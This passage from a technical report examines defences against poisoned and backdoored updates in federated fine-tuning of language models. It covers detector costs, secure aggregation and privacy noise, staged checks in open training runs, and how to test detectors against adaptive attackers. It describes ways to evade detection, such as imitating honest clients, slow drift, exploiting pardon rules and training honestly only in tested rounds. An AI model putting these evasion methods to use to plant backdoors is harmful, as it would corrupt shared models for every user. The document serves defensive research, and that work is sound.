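Grouping clients provided almost no protection on its own in this setting, though it kept backdoor success at 0.5 per cent or less when clients had similar data. Sign reversal provided most of the protection. Pardoning clients then raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Backdoor success rose on FashionMNIST and fell on the other two datasets, so readmitting clients didn't consistently weaken the defence.

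In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, where clients' data differed greatly, the backdoor succeeded on 2.5 per cent of triggered images under FedDLAD, 50.7 per cent under FLTrust and 78.6 per cent under Multi-Metrics. FedDLAD lowered accuracy by about three points, from 77.8 per cent under plain averaging to 74.6 per cent.

Ding and colleagues say that pardons make training fairer, but measure only overall accuracy and backdoor success. These figures don't show whether the clients with the most unusual data benefited. They may not have, because the pardon rule favours the untrusted clients that most resemble the trusted ones. An honest client whose update is at right angles to the reference gets no pardon.

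The rule can also give a pardoned client more influence than a trusted one. In a round with 18 trusted clients and three pardoned ones, the pardoned group gets 3/21 of the weight, or 14 per cent, which the server divides in proportion to each client's similarity to the reference. If those similarities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the client at 0.5 gets 7 per cent, while a trusted client gets 4.8 per cent on average.

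This matters if a malicious client is pardoned. An attacker that imitates other clients could well have a positive similarity to the reference, and results from Ye and colleagues suggest that in a language model, a malicious client could have one without imitating anyone. Ding and colleagues did not test a language model or any attack designed to exploit the pardon. A server that readmits clients to language model training should at least also require them to pass a safety test.

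#### Rollback and human review

If the server detects harm only after merging updates, it can roll back by restoring a saved version of the shared model and repeating the later rounds without the clients responsible. If it detects in round 60 that a client has been malicious since round 20, rolling back discards 40 rounds of everyone's work. Subtracting the client's past updates would be quicker but inexact, because the honest clients have since trained on a model that those updates changed. *FedRecover* estimates what the honest updates would have been without the malicious client. Fine-tuning the merged model can also repair some damage without a rollback.

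The server can decide when to roll back by testing the shared model on safety prompts, but the change from one round to the next may be too small to detect. In Tao and colleagues' simulation, two malicious clients in ten left Llama's Rule score 30 points lower after 100 rounds. If that gap widened steadily, it grew by 0.3 points per round, less than the typical error of a test with 1,000 prompts. Over 20 rounds it would grow by six points, which such a test should detect. The server should therefore compare the current model with one from many rounds earlier, and keep saved versions that go back at least that far.

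Human review is useful when the numbers don't show whether a client is malicious or just unusual. The reviewer can't read the client's texts, but can ask which languages and subjects they cover, compare the answer with what the operator knows about the organisation, and test the returned model on safety prompts. The reviewer can also have the client train on a public sample and check the result against the server's own run on the same sample. A mismatch may reveal faulty hardware. A malicious client could train honestly on the sample, so matching results don't clear it.

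The threshold determines whether review is practical. In the example with 200 clients, if a flag from one view is enough to trigger review, the reviewer gets about 27 clients per round, 18 of them honest. If two views must flag a client, the reviewer gets five or six, nearly all malicious. One way to use both thresholds is to lower the weight of clients flagged by a single view, exclude those flagged by two or more for the round, and review only clients that are flagged repeatedly. A client cleared by the review should get a threshold or a group that fits its data. Otherwise, the detector will probably flag it again in the next round.

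## What the checks cost in computation, memory and privacy

Computing the anomaly scores takes processing time and memory, either on the server or on the clients' machines. It also reduces clients' privacy, because almost every view requires the server to see each client's update separately.

### One round with 100 clients

The table shows the estimated work for one round with 100 clients. An operation is a single multiplication or addition. Computing a cosine similarity takes about two operations per parameter, and running a language model takes about two per parameter for each input token. Each stored number takes 16 bits. The server tests every client's model on 200 probe prompts of 256 tokens each.

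| Task | LoRA updates, 3.41 million parameters | Full updates, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the updates | 0.68 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Cosine similarity to the centre | 6.8 × 10⁸ operations | 1.6 × 10¹² operations |
| Cosine similarity for all 4,950 pairs | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations | 7.9 × 10¹³ operations |
| Probe prompts | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations |

The last row is the same in both columns because the server runs the whole eight-billion-parameter model either way. That row covers only computing the loss on fixed texts. Generating answers takes longer because the model produces them one token at a time.

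A server with an accelerator that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second could compare all pairs of LoRA updates in less than a millisecond. Comparing the products BA instead of the separate factors takes up to 32 times as many operations, which is still negligible. Running the probe prompts would take 14 minutes.

Comparing full updates would take 0.8 seconds of computation, but the updates total 1.6 TB. To avoid loading them all at once, the server can read and compare the same slice of every update, add the results to 4,950 running totals and move on to the next slice. Reading all the data once at 5 GB per second still takes more than five minutes, and receiving it over a 10-gigabit connection takes 21 minutes.

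Probing is slow mainly because the clients train in parallel while the server tests them all by itself. LoRA training takes roughly four operations per parameter per token, so testing one client takes about as much computation as training on 100 texts of 256 tokens. That is a modest amount of work for a client, but the server has to do it 100 times.

The storage needed for history views grows with the total number of clients in the federation. Keeping just the latest update from each of 10,000 clients takes 68 GB for LoRA and 160 TB for full models. Normalisation-layer signatures are much smaller. Consider a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, with two normalisation layers in each and one at the end. If the normalisation layers use scaling factors but no offsets, each signature has 266,240 values, and 10,000 signatures take 5.3 GB.

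### Reported costs and who bears them

Published measurements are hard to compare, because the models, machines and numbers of clients all differ.

| Detector | Tested on | Reported cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESAS | Image classifier, 20 clients a round | 24.37 seconds | Server |
| Safe-FedLLM, client level | Llama3.1-8B, three clients a round | Training takes 2h40m instead of 2h35m | Mostly the server |
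| Safe-FedLLM, step level | The same | The same | Server, plus larger uploads from clients |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow level | The same | The same, and GPU memory rises from 20.62 to 41.24 GB | Mostly the client |
| FedLNS | Small language models, 20 clients a round | No extra uploads | Server, plus unused client work at the start |
| Multi-Model Rotation | Small language models, up to 100 clients | Less time and memory than Flanders | Server, which keeps several models |

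Krauß and Dmitrienko averaged the MESAS figure over ten runs. On the same machine, plain averaging took 0.12 seconds, Krum 6.02, FLAME 7.92 and FLTrust 25.12. FLTrust is slow because the server trains its own model. Auror, an older defence that clusters clients on individual parameters, took 12 hours. FoolsGold took only 0.14 seconds because it reads a single layer.

MESAS would take much longer than 24 seconds to check full updates to a large model. If its running time grew in proportion to the numbers of parameters and clients, checking 100 LoRA updates would take 38 seconds and checking 100 full updates would take about 25 hours. This is a crude extrapolation from one image classifier, but it suggests that a full-model version would need faster code or fewer measurements.

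Tao and colleagues measured five extra minutes, or three seconds per round and one second per client. This probably excludes the time spent simulating the federation that produces the probe's labelled attacks. Checking at the step level also increases uploads by about 12 per cent for a client that sends its first-layer B matrices after each of its ten local steps.

The shadow level doubles the client's memory use to 41.24 GB, although its 3.41 million extra trainable parameters should need only tens of megabytes, even with their gradients and optimiser state. This suggests that the client loads a second copy of the whole model to train both branches at once. A client with a 24 GB graphics card could take part in ordinary training but not in this version. Training the two branches in turn on one copy should avoid most of the extra memory use, but would nearly double local training time.

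As Li and colleagues describe it, FedLNS leaves the shared model unchanged until the history bank covers enough clients. With their default settings, this discards about six rounds of work, or 120 local training runs.

Behfar and Mortier report that Multi-Model Rotation had the lowest running time of the four methods they compared, including training with no defence. It also used less memory than training without a defence, although it keeps several models. Extra work can't reduce running time or memory use, so something else must have affected these measurements, and they don't isolate how much time and memory the defence adds. They also don't capture a drawback for learning. With three models and little overlap between groups, each model receives only about a third of the clients' updates.

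### Smaller measurements

A random projection shrinks each update to k numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates. In a version that needs little computation, the server randomly assigns each parameter to one of k totals, gives it a random sign and adds it to that total. It uses the same assignments and signs for every client in the round. The squared distance between two projected updates is then correct on average, with a typical relative error of √(2/k).

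When k is 1,000, the error is 4.5 per cent, and 100 LoRA updates shrink from 0.68 GB to 0.2 MB. Projecting them takes about 3.4 × 10⁸ operations, whereas multiplying each update by a full matrix of random numbers would take 6.8 × 10¹¹, 20 times as many as comparing the original updates directly. Projection is therefore most useful for full models and long histories.

The loss of detail matters for small deviations. In the earlier LoRA example, a malicious client that changes 1,000 parameters adds 0.26 per cent to its squared distance from the centre. The projection error is 17 times as large. To reduce the error to 0.26 per cent, the server would have to keep about 290,000 numbers per client.

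Measuring only some layers saves work without adding random error, but leaves the other layers unchecked. The server can measure different layers each round. If it picks four of 32 at random, it checks each layer once every eight rounds on average, so it may merge several harmful updates before it measures a layer that reveals them.

### Testing only some clients

Since parameter views are so much cheaper than probe prompts, the server can use them to decide which clients to test. If the cheap check costs c₁ per client, the prompts cost c₂, and the server sends a share r of clients on to the prompts, the expected cost per client is:

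c₁ + r c₂

For LoRA, c₁ is tiny, so r determines almost the whole cost. In the vote example, one view flags the imitator in 30 per cent of rounds at a cut-off that flags 2 per cent of honest clients. If the server lowers that cut-off until 10 per cent of honest clients go on to the prompts, 60 per cent of such imitators also go on, assuming normally distributed scores.

The table assumes ten imitators among 100 clients, and prompts that expose 90 per cent of the imitators they test.

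| Scheme | Clients tested | Operations | Imitators caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 100 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.0 |
| Test 15 clients at random | 15 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 |
| Test those that fail the cheap check | 15 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |
| The same, plus a random tenth of the rest | 23.5 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Using the lightweight check to choose which clients to test finds four times as many malicious clients per test as choosing at random. But the check misses four of the ten imitators, and better test prompts can't catch them because they are never tested.

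The random tenth adds little in a single round, but over many rounds it helps catch clients that always pass the low-compute check, as a careful imitator might. The server has a 9 per cent chance of exposing such a client each round, and an 85 per cent chance over 20 rounds.

The server can save a little more computation by excluding extreme outliers without testing them and using the test prompts only on borderline cases. This saves little when outliers are rare, and an honest client with unusual data loses the test that could have cleared it.

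Another option is to run fewer tests. Testing only the merged model takes a hundredth of the work of testing every client, but it reveals harm only after the merge. Testing at unpredictable intervals would be safer than using the fixed ones in Multi-Model Rotation, because an attacker that knows the schedule could train honestly in the rounds that are tested.

### Staged checks in open training runs

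Gauntlet, a system for rewarding contributors to open training runs, checks updates in stages. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval and earn cryptocurrency for useful updates. A validator judges the updates, as the server does in federated training, using two kinds of checks.

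The checks that need little computation cover a large share of participants, always including those whose updates currently count. The validator looks for updates that are missing, late or in the wrong format. Each participant also sends two parameter values from every tensor (a block of the model's parameters), which the validator uses to estimate how many training steps separate the participant's copy of the model from its own. A gap of more than three steps counts as a failure. Each failure multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five in a row reduce that part to about 24 per cent of its earlier value.

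The expensive check covers five randomly chosen participants per round. The validator applies a small fraction β of the update and measures how much the loss L falls:

L(wₜ) − L(wₜ + βΔᵢ)

The validator measures how much each participant's update reduces the model's loss on random training text and on the text assigned to that participant. An update trained on the assigned text should help more on that text than on random text, unlike one copied from another participant. Because these measurements vary a great deal from round to round, the validator uses them to rank the five participants against one another and updates a long-term rating for each. The updates from the 15 participants with the highest overall scores are then merged with equal weight.

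At least ten of those 15 updates enter the model each round without a loss test. If 30 people take part, a participant with a good rating who starts sending harmful updates has a 40 per cent chance of going untested for five rounds. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss malicious behaviour its checks don't measure, and that one very large update could do damage before the sender's score falls. They therefore rescale all updates to the same length, and say that this greatly reduced the influence of faulty or malicious participants.

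*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later used Gauntlet at a much larger scale, training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, again with open participation. The validator ran the checks that needed little computation on every participant and the loss tests on a subset, and it scaled updates relative to their median length. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text.

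Compression helped make this practical by reducing each update from 288 GB, at 32 bits per parameter, to about 2 GB. Participants sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. But compression would complicate parameter views, because two honest participants may send largely different sets of parameters, which lowers the cosine similarity between their updates. Each participant also carries unsent changes over to later rounds, so an update partly reflects earlier training.

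These runs show that staged checks are computationally practical and compatible with training a competent model. They provide little evidence about how well the checks catch imitators, because neither result includes the number of malicious participants or the share caught. Gauntlet also requires the checker to know the training text. In a federation with private data, the server can't assign a hospital its clinic notes and then check whether the hospital trained on them.

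### The conflict with secure aggregation

An individual update can reveal something about the texts a client trained on, and the detector AdaAggRL uses this to infer clients' data. Secure aggregation prevents such inference by hiding each update and revealing only the sum.

In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, for each parameter. One client adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients want to send 2, 3 and 10. The first and second share a mask of 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 70:

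- The first sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72.
- The second sends 3 − 50 + 70 = 23.
- The third sends 10 − 20 − 70 = −80.

The sum is correct at 15, but the server can't tell that one client sent a much larger number than the others. Real systems draw masks from such a wide range that a masked value reveals nothing about the original. In a round with 100 clients, each client generates 99 masks per parameter, or about 340 million random numbers for a LoRA update and 790 billion for a full update.

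The server can still test and repair the merged model, but it can't score individual clients or use robust aggregation rules such as Krum or the median, because scoring and these rules both need each client's separate update.

*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) proposes DifFense, a behavioural detector for servers that can't read the parameters. The server starts with about 20 images and alters them step by step until the clients' models split into two groups with clearly different predictions. It then treats the smaller group as suspicious if the gap between the groups is large enough. In tests on two image datasets, with up to three attackers among 50 clients, DifFense detected every malicious client and wrongly flagged between 4 and 9 per cent of honest ones.

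DifFense doesn't resolve the conflict, however, because the server must run inputs through each client's model and see the outputs, and ordinary secure aggregation hides the individual models from the server. If clients ran the queries themselves, a malicious one could use a different model from the one it submitted. DifFense also alters the images by following gradients through the clients' models. A server that sees only outputs would need many more queries to estimate those gradients.

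### What privacy noise does to the scores

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one client by capping the length of each update and adding random noise. The cap makes the length view less useful because every update that exceeds it is shortened to the same length.

The effect of the noise depends on who adds it. If the server adds it after merging the updates, the detector works on updates without noise and its scores don't change. The privacy guarantee then has to account for the fact that one client's data can influence whether the server excludes another client.

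If clients add the noise before sending their updates, it reaches the detector. Suppose two updates have length 1 and a cosine similarity of ρ, and each client adds independent noise with standard deviation s to all D parameters. The similarity falls to about:

ρ / (1 + s²D)

The table applies this to LoRA updates with 3.41 million parameters. One pair starts with a similarity of 0.6 and the other with 0.3.

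| Noise per parameter, s | First pair | Second pair | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.136 | 0.068 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 |

At the lowest noise level, the two pairs are still easy to tell apart, but a fixed threshold of 0.25 would now flag every client. At a noise level of 0.01, the gap between the pairs is only 1.6 times the random error, and at 0.1 the scores can't be used to tell them apart.

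The higher noise levels are realistic. Suppose the privacy guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of 1 per parameter in the sum of all updates. If 10,000 clients share the task equally, each adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If only 100 clients take part, each must add 0.1, which makes the noise vector 185 times as long as the update. Running probe prompts on a model with that noisy update applied would mostly measure the noise.

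### Partial remedies and their costs

#### Checking groups

The server can divide 100 clients into ten groups and use secure aggregation within each one. It can then compare the ten sums or test ten merged models instead of 100 individual ones, which cuts the computation needed for probing by 90 per cent. Each client also needs only nine masks per parameter instead of 99. But clients have less privacy, because each update is combined with only nine others instead of 99. Malicious clients are also harder to detect, because averaging ten updates divides one client's deviation by ten but the random variation only by √10. At the same false positive rate of 2 per cent, a view that flags 30 per cent of imitators individually would flag about 6 per cent of groups that contain one.

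Reshuffling the groups every round helps identify a malicious client, but it also weakens privacy for every client, because the calculation that isolates a malicious client's steady influence can also isolate an honest client's. If the operator can identify individual clients this way, secure aggregation no longer provides all the privacy it was meant to.

#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Clients verify which program is running there and send it their encrypted updates. The program runs the detector and releases only the merged model. The detector can use every view, including history and behaviour, but clients have to trust the processor's manufacturer and accept the risk that secrets leak through timing or other side effects. They also have to check that the program doesn't reveal too much through its flags.

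Parameter views on LoRA updates need little memory and computation, so they suit this arrangement. But testing 100 clients with probe prompts would take nearly 23 hours on a processor that sustains 10¹² operations per second, so the operator would need a protected accelerator or a much smaller set of tests.

#### Proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that its update meets a condition, such as a length below 1.2, without revealing the update. The client does most of the extra computation, because producing a proof usually takes far more computation than the check itself. Even for a length check, the proof has to cover the squares of all 3.41 million LoRA parameters in every round.

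A client can prove facts only about data it has. It can't compare its update with the median of the current round, because it doesn't know the other updates, but it could compare it with a reference from the previous round. The conditions also have to be public, so an attacker knows which limits to meet and can produce a valid proof for a malicious update that stays within them.

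## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector's error rates depend on the model, the clients' data and the attackers in the test, so an operator can't take them from a paper. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that the same defence can behave very differently when researchers divide the data among clients in another way. The operator therefore needs to test the detector on a simulated federation that resembles the real one but has known malicious clients.

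### What a benchmark of 17 defences found

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under common conditions, because earlier papers had usually tested a defence against only a few attacks, using their own settings. The tests used two image datasets, two training algorithms, and client data that was either similar or different across clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

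The table shows their average results for plain averaging and three defences. The accuracy figures cover attacks that mainly try to make the model worse, and the attack success figures cover attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer, mostly backdoors.

| Defence | MNIST, accuracy | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
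| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 32.5% | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% | 67.4% | 17.9% |

Multi-Krum would rank first of the four if tested only against backdoors on CIFAR-10, but last, below having no defence, if tested only against sabotage on MNIST.

Crude attacks often did more damage than subtle ones. On CIFAR-10, random noise lowered average accuracy across the defences from 71.2 to 50.3 per cent, while copying an honest client's update lowered it only to 65.5 per cent. Tests of a detector built to catch imitators should therefore also include simple attacks such as random noise.

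When clients held different data, Zhang and colleagues found almost no robust defence against either kind of attack. They tested only one degree of difference between clients' data, every client took part in every round, and they did not measure how many honest clients each defence excluded. FoolsGold failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings did not suit the data, and some other defences needed a lower learning rate when clients' data differed, which makes the comparison less even.

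Zhang and colleagues also note that some papers claim to use FedAvg but run a related algorithm, FedOpt, with a server step size of 1. The difference matters little, because the two give the same merged model when client weights are equal. The amount of local training matters more, because sabotage did more damage when clients trained once between merges than when they trained several times. A test should therefore copy the real federation's local training schedule.

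### The test procedure

The operator should first write down the threat model: how many clients the attackers control, what they want, whether they cooperate, whether they can return under new names, and what they know about the detector. The operator should also list the attackers the test leaves out, as Li and colleagues do for imitators and false identities.

The threat model should also define failure. Krauß and Dmitrienko count a backdoor as successful if it works on more than 60 per cent of triggered inputs, whereas Fenaux and colleagues use 50 per cent. A backdoor that works 55 per cent of the time therefore counts as successful only under Fenaux and colleagues' definition. Many operators would want a much lower limit than either.

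The first run should contain no attackers, so that every flag is a false positive and the run measures the false positive rate. The operator should set thresholds on one group of honest clients and measure the rate on another, because thresholds usually produce fewer false positives on the data used to choose them. Comparing this run with one that trains the same federation without the detector shows how much the exclusions reduce the model's quality, especially for clients with rare languages or subjects.

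The next runs vary the conditions, first one at a time and then together:

- **Data differences.** Raj and colleagues found that most studies use a single setting, usually with simple differences in the mix of image labels. They recommend varying the strength of the differences, combining several kinds and letting them change over time. For text, this could mean different languages, subjects and amounts of data.
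- **Malicious share.** The range should run from no malicious clients to just under half. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests with 50 clients, raising the share from 10 to 48 per cent lowered average accuracy by about 35 per cent under Krum but only about 1 per cent under FLTrust.
- **Participation.** Clients should take part in every round in some runs and only occasionally in others, since history views depend on repeat appearances.

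The operator then adds known attacks, including general sabotage, backdoors, training on harmful answers and slow drift. Behfar and Mortier found slow drift the hardest to detect, so leaving it out could make a detector look much better than it is.

#### The adaptive test

A separate team should then try to defeat the detector with full knowledge of its code, thresholds and stored history. The people who built the detector are likely to test the weaknesses they already thought of. Krauß and Dmitrienko note that papers define an "adaptive attacker" differently, and that earlier work had not considered one that adapts to several metrics at once. The test report should therefore state exactly what the team knew and tried. At a minimum, the test should cover:

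- attackers that try to look normal on all views together
- small deviations that add up over many rounds
- one malicious client acting alone, and several acting together
- clients that behave honestly at first and turn malicious later
- malicious clients in groups with looser thresholds
- attempts to exploit the server's responses, such as skipped rounds and readmission
- backdoors whose triggers the detector's builders do not know

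In the hardest version, the attacking team also sees the honest updates from the current round, as in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. Fenaux and colleagues require the attacker to preserve the model's ordinary accuracy, because an operator would notice a badly damaged model and not deploy it.

A failed attempt to defeat the detector is weak evidence that it is robust if the team attacking it had little time or skill. The operator should record the number of attempts and the computing time, and check that the same team can defeat a simpler detector with the same resources.

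#### Repeated runs

Every test needs several random seeds, each of which should change how the data are divided, which clients are malicious and which clients take part in each round. If a detector fails badly in one run out of five on average, three runs have a 51 per cent chance of missing the problem. Fourteen runs reduce that chance to 4 per cent. The operator should look at the worst run as well as the average, since the real federation will train only once.

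### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of malicious updates flagged when the false positive rate is fixed, for example at 1 per cent |
| Time to detection | Rounds from a client's first malicious update to its first flag, with missed clients counted separately |
| Harm | Loss of safety or rise in backdoor success, compared with the same run without attackers |
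| Usefulness | Performance on ordinary tasks, overall and for each group of clients |
| Cost | Extra time, memory and uploads for the server and the clients |

Fixing the false positive rate makes detection rates comparable. Behfar and Mortier use AUC, which averages performance over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the honest clients. If honest and malicious scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.8 catches only 19 per cent of malicious cases at a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

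Average time to detection can mislead if it leaves out attackers the detector never caught. For example, a detector that flags two of ten malicious clients immediately and misses the other eight would have an average delay of zero.

The safety of the final model doesn't show how many honest updates a detector flagged by mistake. A server that rejected every update would keep all of the original model's refusals but waste the clients' training. Tao and colleagues tested detection at the step level and the client level. On BeaverTails and WildChat, the two levels ended with nearly equal safety scores, although the step level flagged more than four times the share of honest updates.

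A detector's accuracy, the share of clients it classifies correctly, is misleading when attackers are rare. If ten of 1,000 clients are malicious, a detector that never flags anyone is 99 per cent accurate. A detector that catches eight of the ten but wrongly flags 20 honest clients is far more useful, yet it is only 97.8 per cent accurate.

Combined scores can hide similar trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues rate defences against backdoors and similar attacks by adding the share of normal accuracy kept to the share of attacks that fail, so a perfect score is 2. A score of 1.75, about the best they found when comparing training algorithms, could mean that the model keeps all its accuracy but the backdoor works a quarter of the time, or that the backdoor never works but the model loses a quarter of its accuracy.

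Operators need to measure a detector's running time on their own system. Zhang and colleagues found that FoolsGold took 1,634 times as long as plain averaging, and Auror 194 times as long, but Krauß and Dmitrienko found Auror far slower than FoolsGold. The two studies used different models and code, so neither set of figures would be a safe guide to running time on a language model.

### How many honest clients the test needs

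A test with no false flags doesn't show that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false flags in n independent honest client-rounds is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a detector raises no false flags in 750 client-rounds, the upper limit on its false-flag rate is about 0.4 per cent, so a federation with 200 honest clients per round could still see almost one false flag per round. With one false flag in the 750, the limit rises to 0.6 per cent, and with three it is 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 independent client-rounds with no false flags.

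Several rounds from the same client count for less, because the client's data stay much the same. If each client contributes m rounds and the outcomes of any two of its rounds have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent client-rounds is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 750 client-rounds without a false flag.

| Clients and rounds | Correlation | Equivalent independent client-rounds | Upper limit |
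|---|---|---|---|
| 750 clients, one round each | Not applicable | 750 | 0.4% |
| 50 clients, 15 rounds each | 0.1 | 313 | 1.0% |
| 50 clients, 15 rounds each | 0.5 | 94 | 3.1% |
| 50 clients, 15 rounds each | 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

The operator can't estimate this correlation from a test with no false flags, so the cautious choice is to count each client once. Clients in the same round aren't fully independent either, because the server often compares them with the same centre.

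Small federations are a poor guide to false positive rates. Tao and colleagues' shadow level flagged none of what were probably 40 honest updates, but these came from at most seven clients, because three of the ten were malicious. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the false positive rate is 7 per cent if the updates are independent, but 35 per cent if each client's result never changes between rounds. A small test can also miss whole types of client. If a tenth of the real clients have unusual data, a random sample of ten has a 35 per cent chance of including none of them.

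Estimating a detection rate also requires a large enough sample. If a detector catches all 20 independent malicious clients in a test, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on its detection rate is only 86 per cent.

### Testing whether several views help

To find out whether multiple views work better than one, the operator should compare a detector that uses the best single view, one that uses all views, and versions that each leave out a different view. All of them should have the same false positive rate on honest clients. Otherwise the full detector may catch more attackers only because it flags more clients overall.

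The versions should also have the same computing budget. If the full detector spends half its time on safety prompts and half on other measurements, the version that uses only safety prompts should get twice as many of them. A view that needs little computation, such as length, can't use a large budget, so the operator should also report the harm at several budgets.

The attacker must adapt to each version of the detector separately, with the same time and number of attempts for each. An attacker tuned to a single distance may stand out on every other view, which would make the full detector look better than it is. Huang and colleagues compared metrics, and Tabassum and Wu compared views, but both ran the same attacks against every version, so their results don't show how the versions compare when the attacker adapts to each one.

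The main result is how much an attacker can harm the final model under each version of the detector. If using several views helps, the harm should be clearly less with the full detector than with the best single view. The operator should choose that single view after the attacker has adapted, then compare it with the full detector on separate runs so that a lucky result doesn't decide the comparison.

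Leaving out one view shows whether it adds anything to the others. If the harm from attacks doesn't change, the view may be useless, or another view may detect the same attacks. Removing both views would show which explanation is right.

With five views, this comparison covers 11 versions of the detector: the full detector, five with only one view and five with one view missing. At 14 runs each, that makes 154 runs. Tao and colleagues needed 2 hours and 40 minutes for a Llama training run. At that rate, the comparison would take 17 days on one machine, or nearly six months if the attacker gets ten attempts per run. A team could use a smaller model to search for attacks and run only the most successful ones on the full model, though some attacks may work only at full size.

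### What published detectors have faced

The table compares the conditions under which researchers tested six detectors. The Multi-Metrics row describes tests by Fenaux and colleagues, and the other rows describe tests by each detector's own developers.

| Detector | Model type | Clients | Differences in honest clients' data | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM | Language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | 10, three per round | Small, with one collection of conversations per run | No |
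| FedLNS | Small language models trained from scratch | 200, 20 per round | None, or different parts of the same text | No, imitators excluded |
| Multi-Model Rotation | Small language models | 100 | Different selections of short sentence openings | No |
| MESAS | Image classifiers and one text classifier | 20 in most tests | From none to very large | Yes, on images |
| Multi-Metrics | Image classifiers | 20 | Both similar and different data | Yes, with full knowledge |
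| FedDLAD | Image classifiers | 50, half per round | Both similar and different data | None aimed at its pardon rule |

None of the three detectors tested on generative language models faced an adaptive attacker; only two detectors did, and both protected image classifiers. Safe-FedLLM's tests come closest to a real fine-tuning project because they used large models, but they also had the smallest federation in the table, and the honest clients had similar data.

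### Signs of failure in operation

After deployment, the operator no longer knows which clients are malicious, so it has to watch for changes from the results it saw in testing. The easiest thing to monitor is the number of flags. If the tested false positive rate is 2 per cent, 1,000 honest client-rounds should produce about 20 flags. If flags are independent, fewer than 12 or more than 29 would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. A rise could mean an attack or a change in honest clients' data, while a fall could mean the scores have drifted. Tao and colleagues' probe showed that a detector that works at the start of training still needs checking near the end.

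Other warning signs call for a closer look:

- The merged model refuses fewer harmful requests, but the detector flags no more clients than usual.
- The same clients collect most of the flags, especially if they share a language or subject.
- Two views that usually agree begin to give different results, or one stops producing usable scores.
- The server skips rounds more often, or reviewers clear most of the clients they examine.
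- The model gets worse for one group of clients while its overall score stays the same.

The operator can also check the detector with updates it knows are harmful. At random intervals, the server scores a stored update from the earlier tests alongside the real ones, but never merges it into the model or adds it to the history. If the detector used to catch nine in ten of these updates and now catches only five, it has become less sensitive. The stored updates must come from the current base model and a similar stage of training, or the drop may only reflect their age.

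The old error rates can become invalid when the base model, LoRA rank, learning rate or number of clients per round changes, or when a group of clients with a new language joins. After any of these changes, the operator should at least repeat the attacker-free run and reset the thresholds before letting the detector exclude any client. A new base model also requires another adaptive test.
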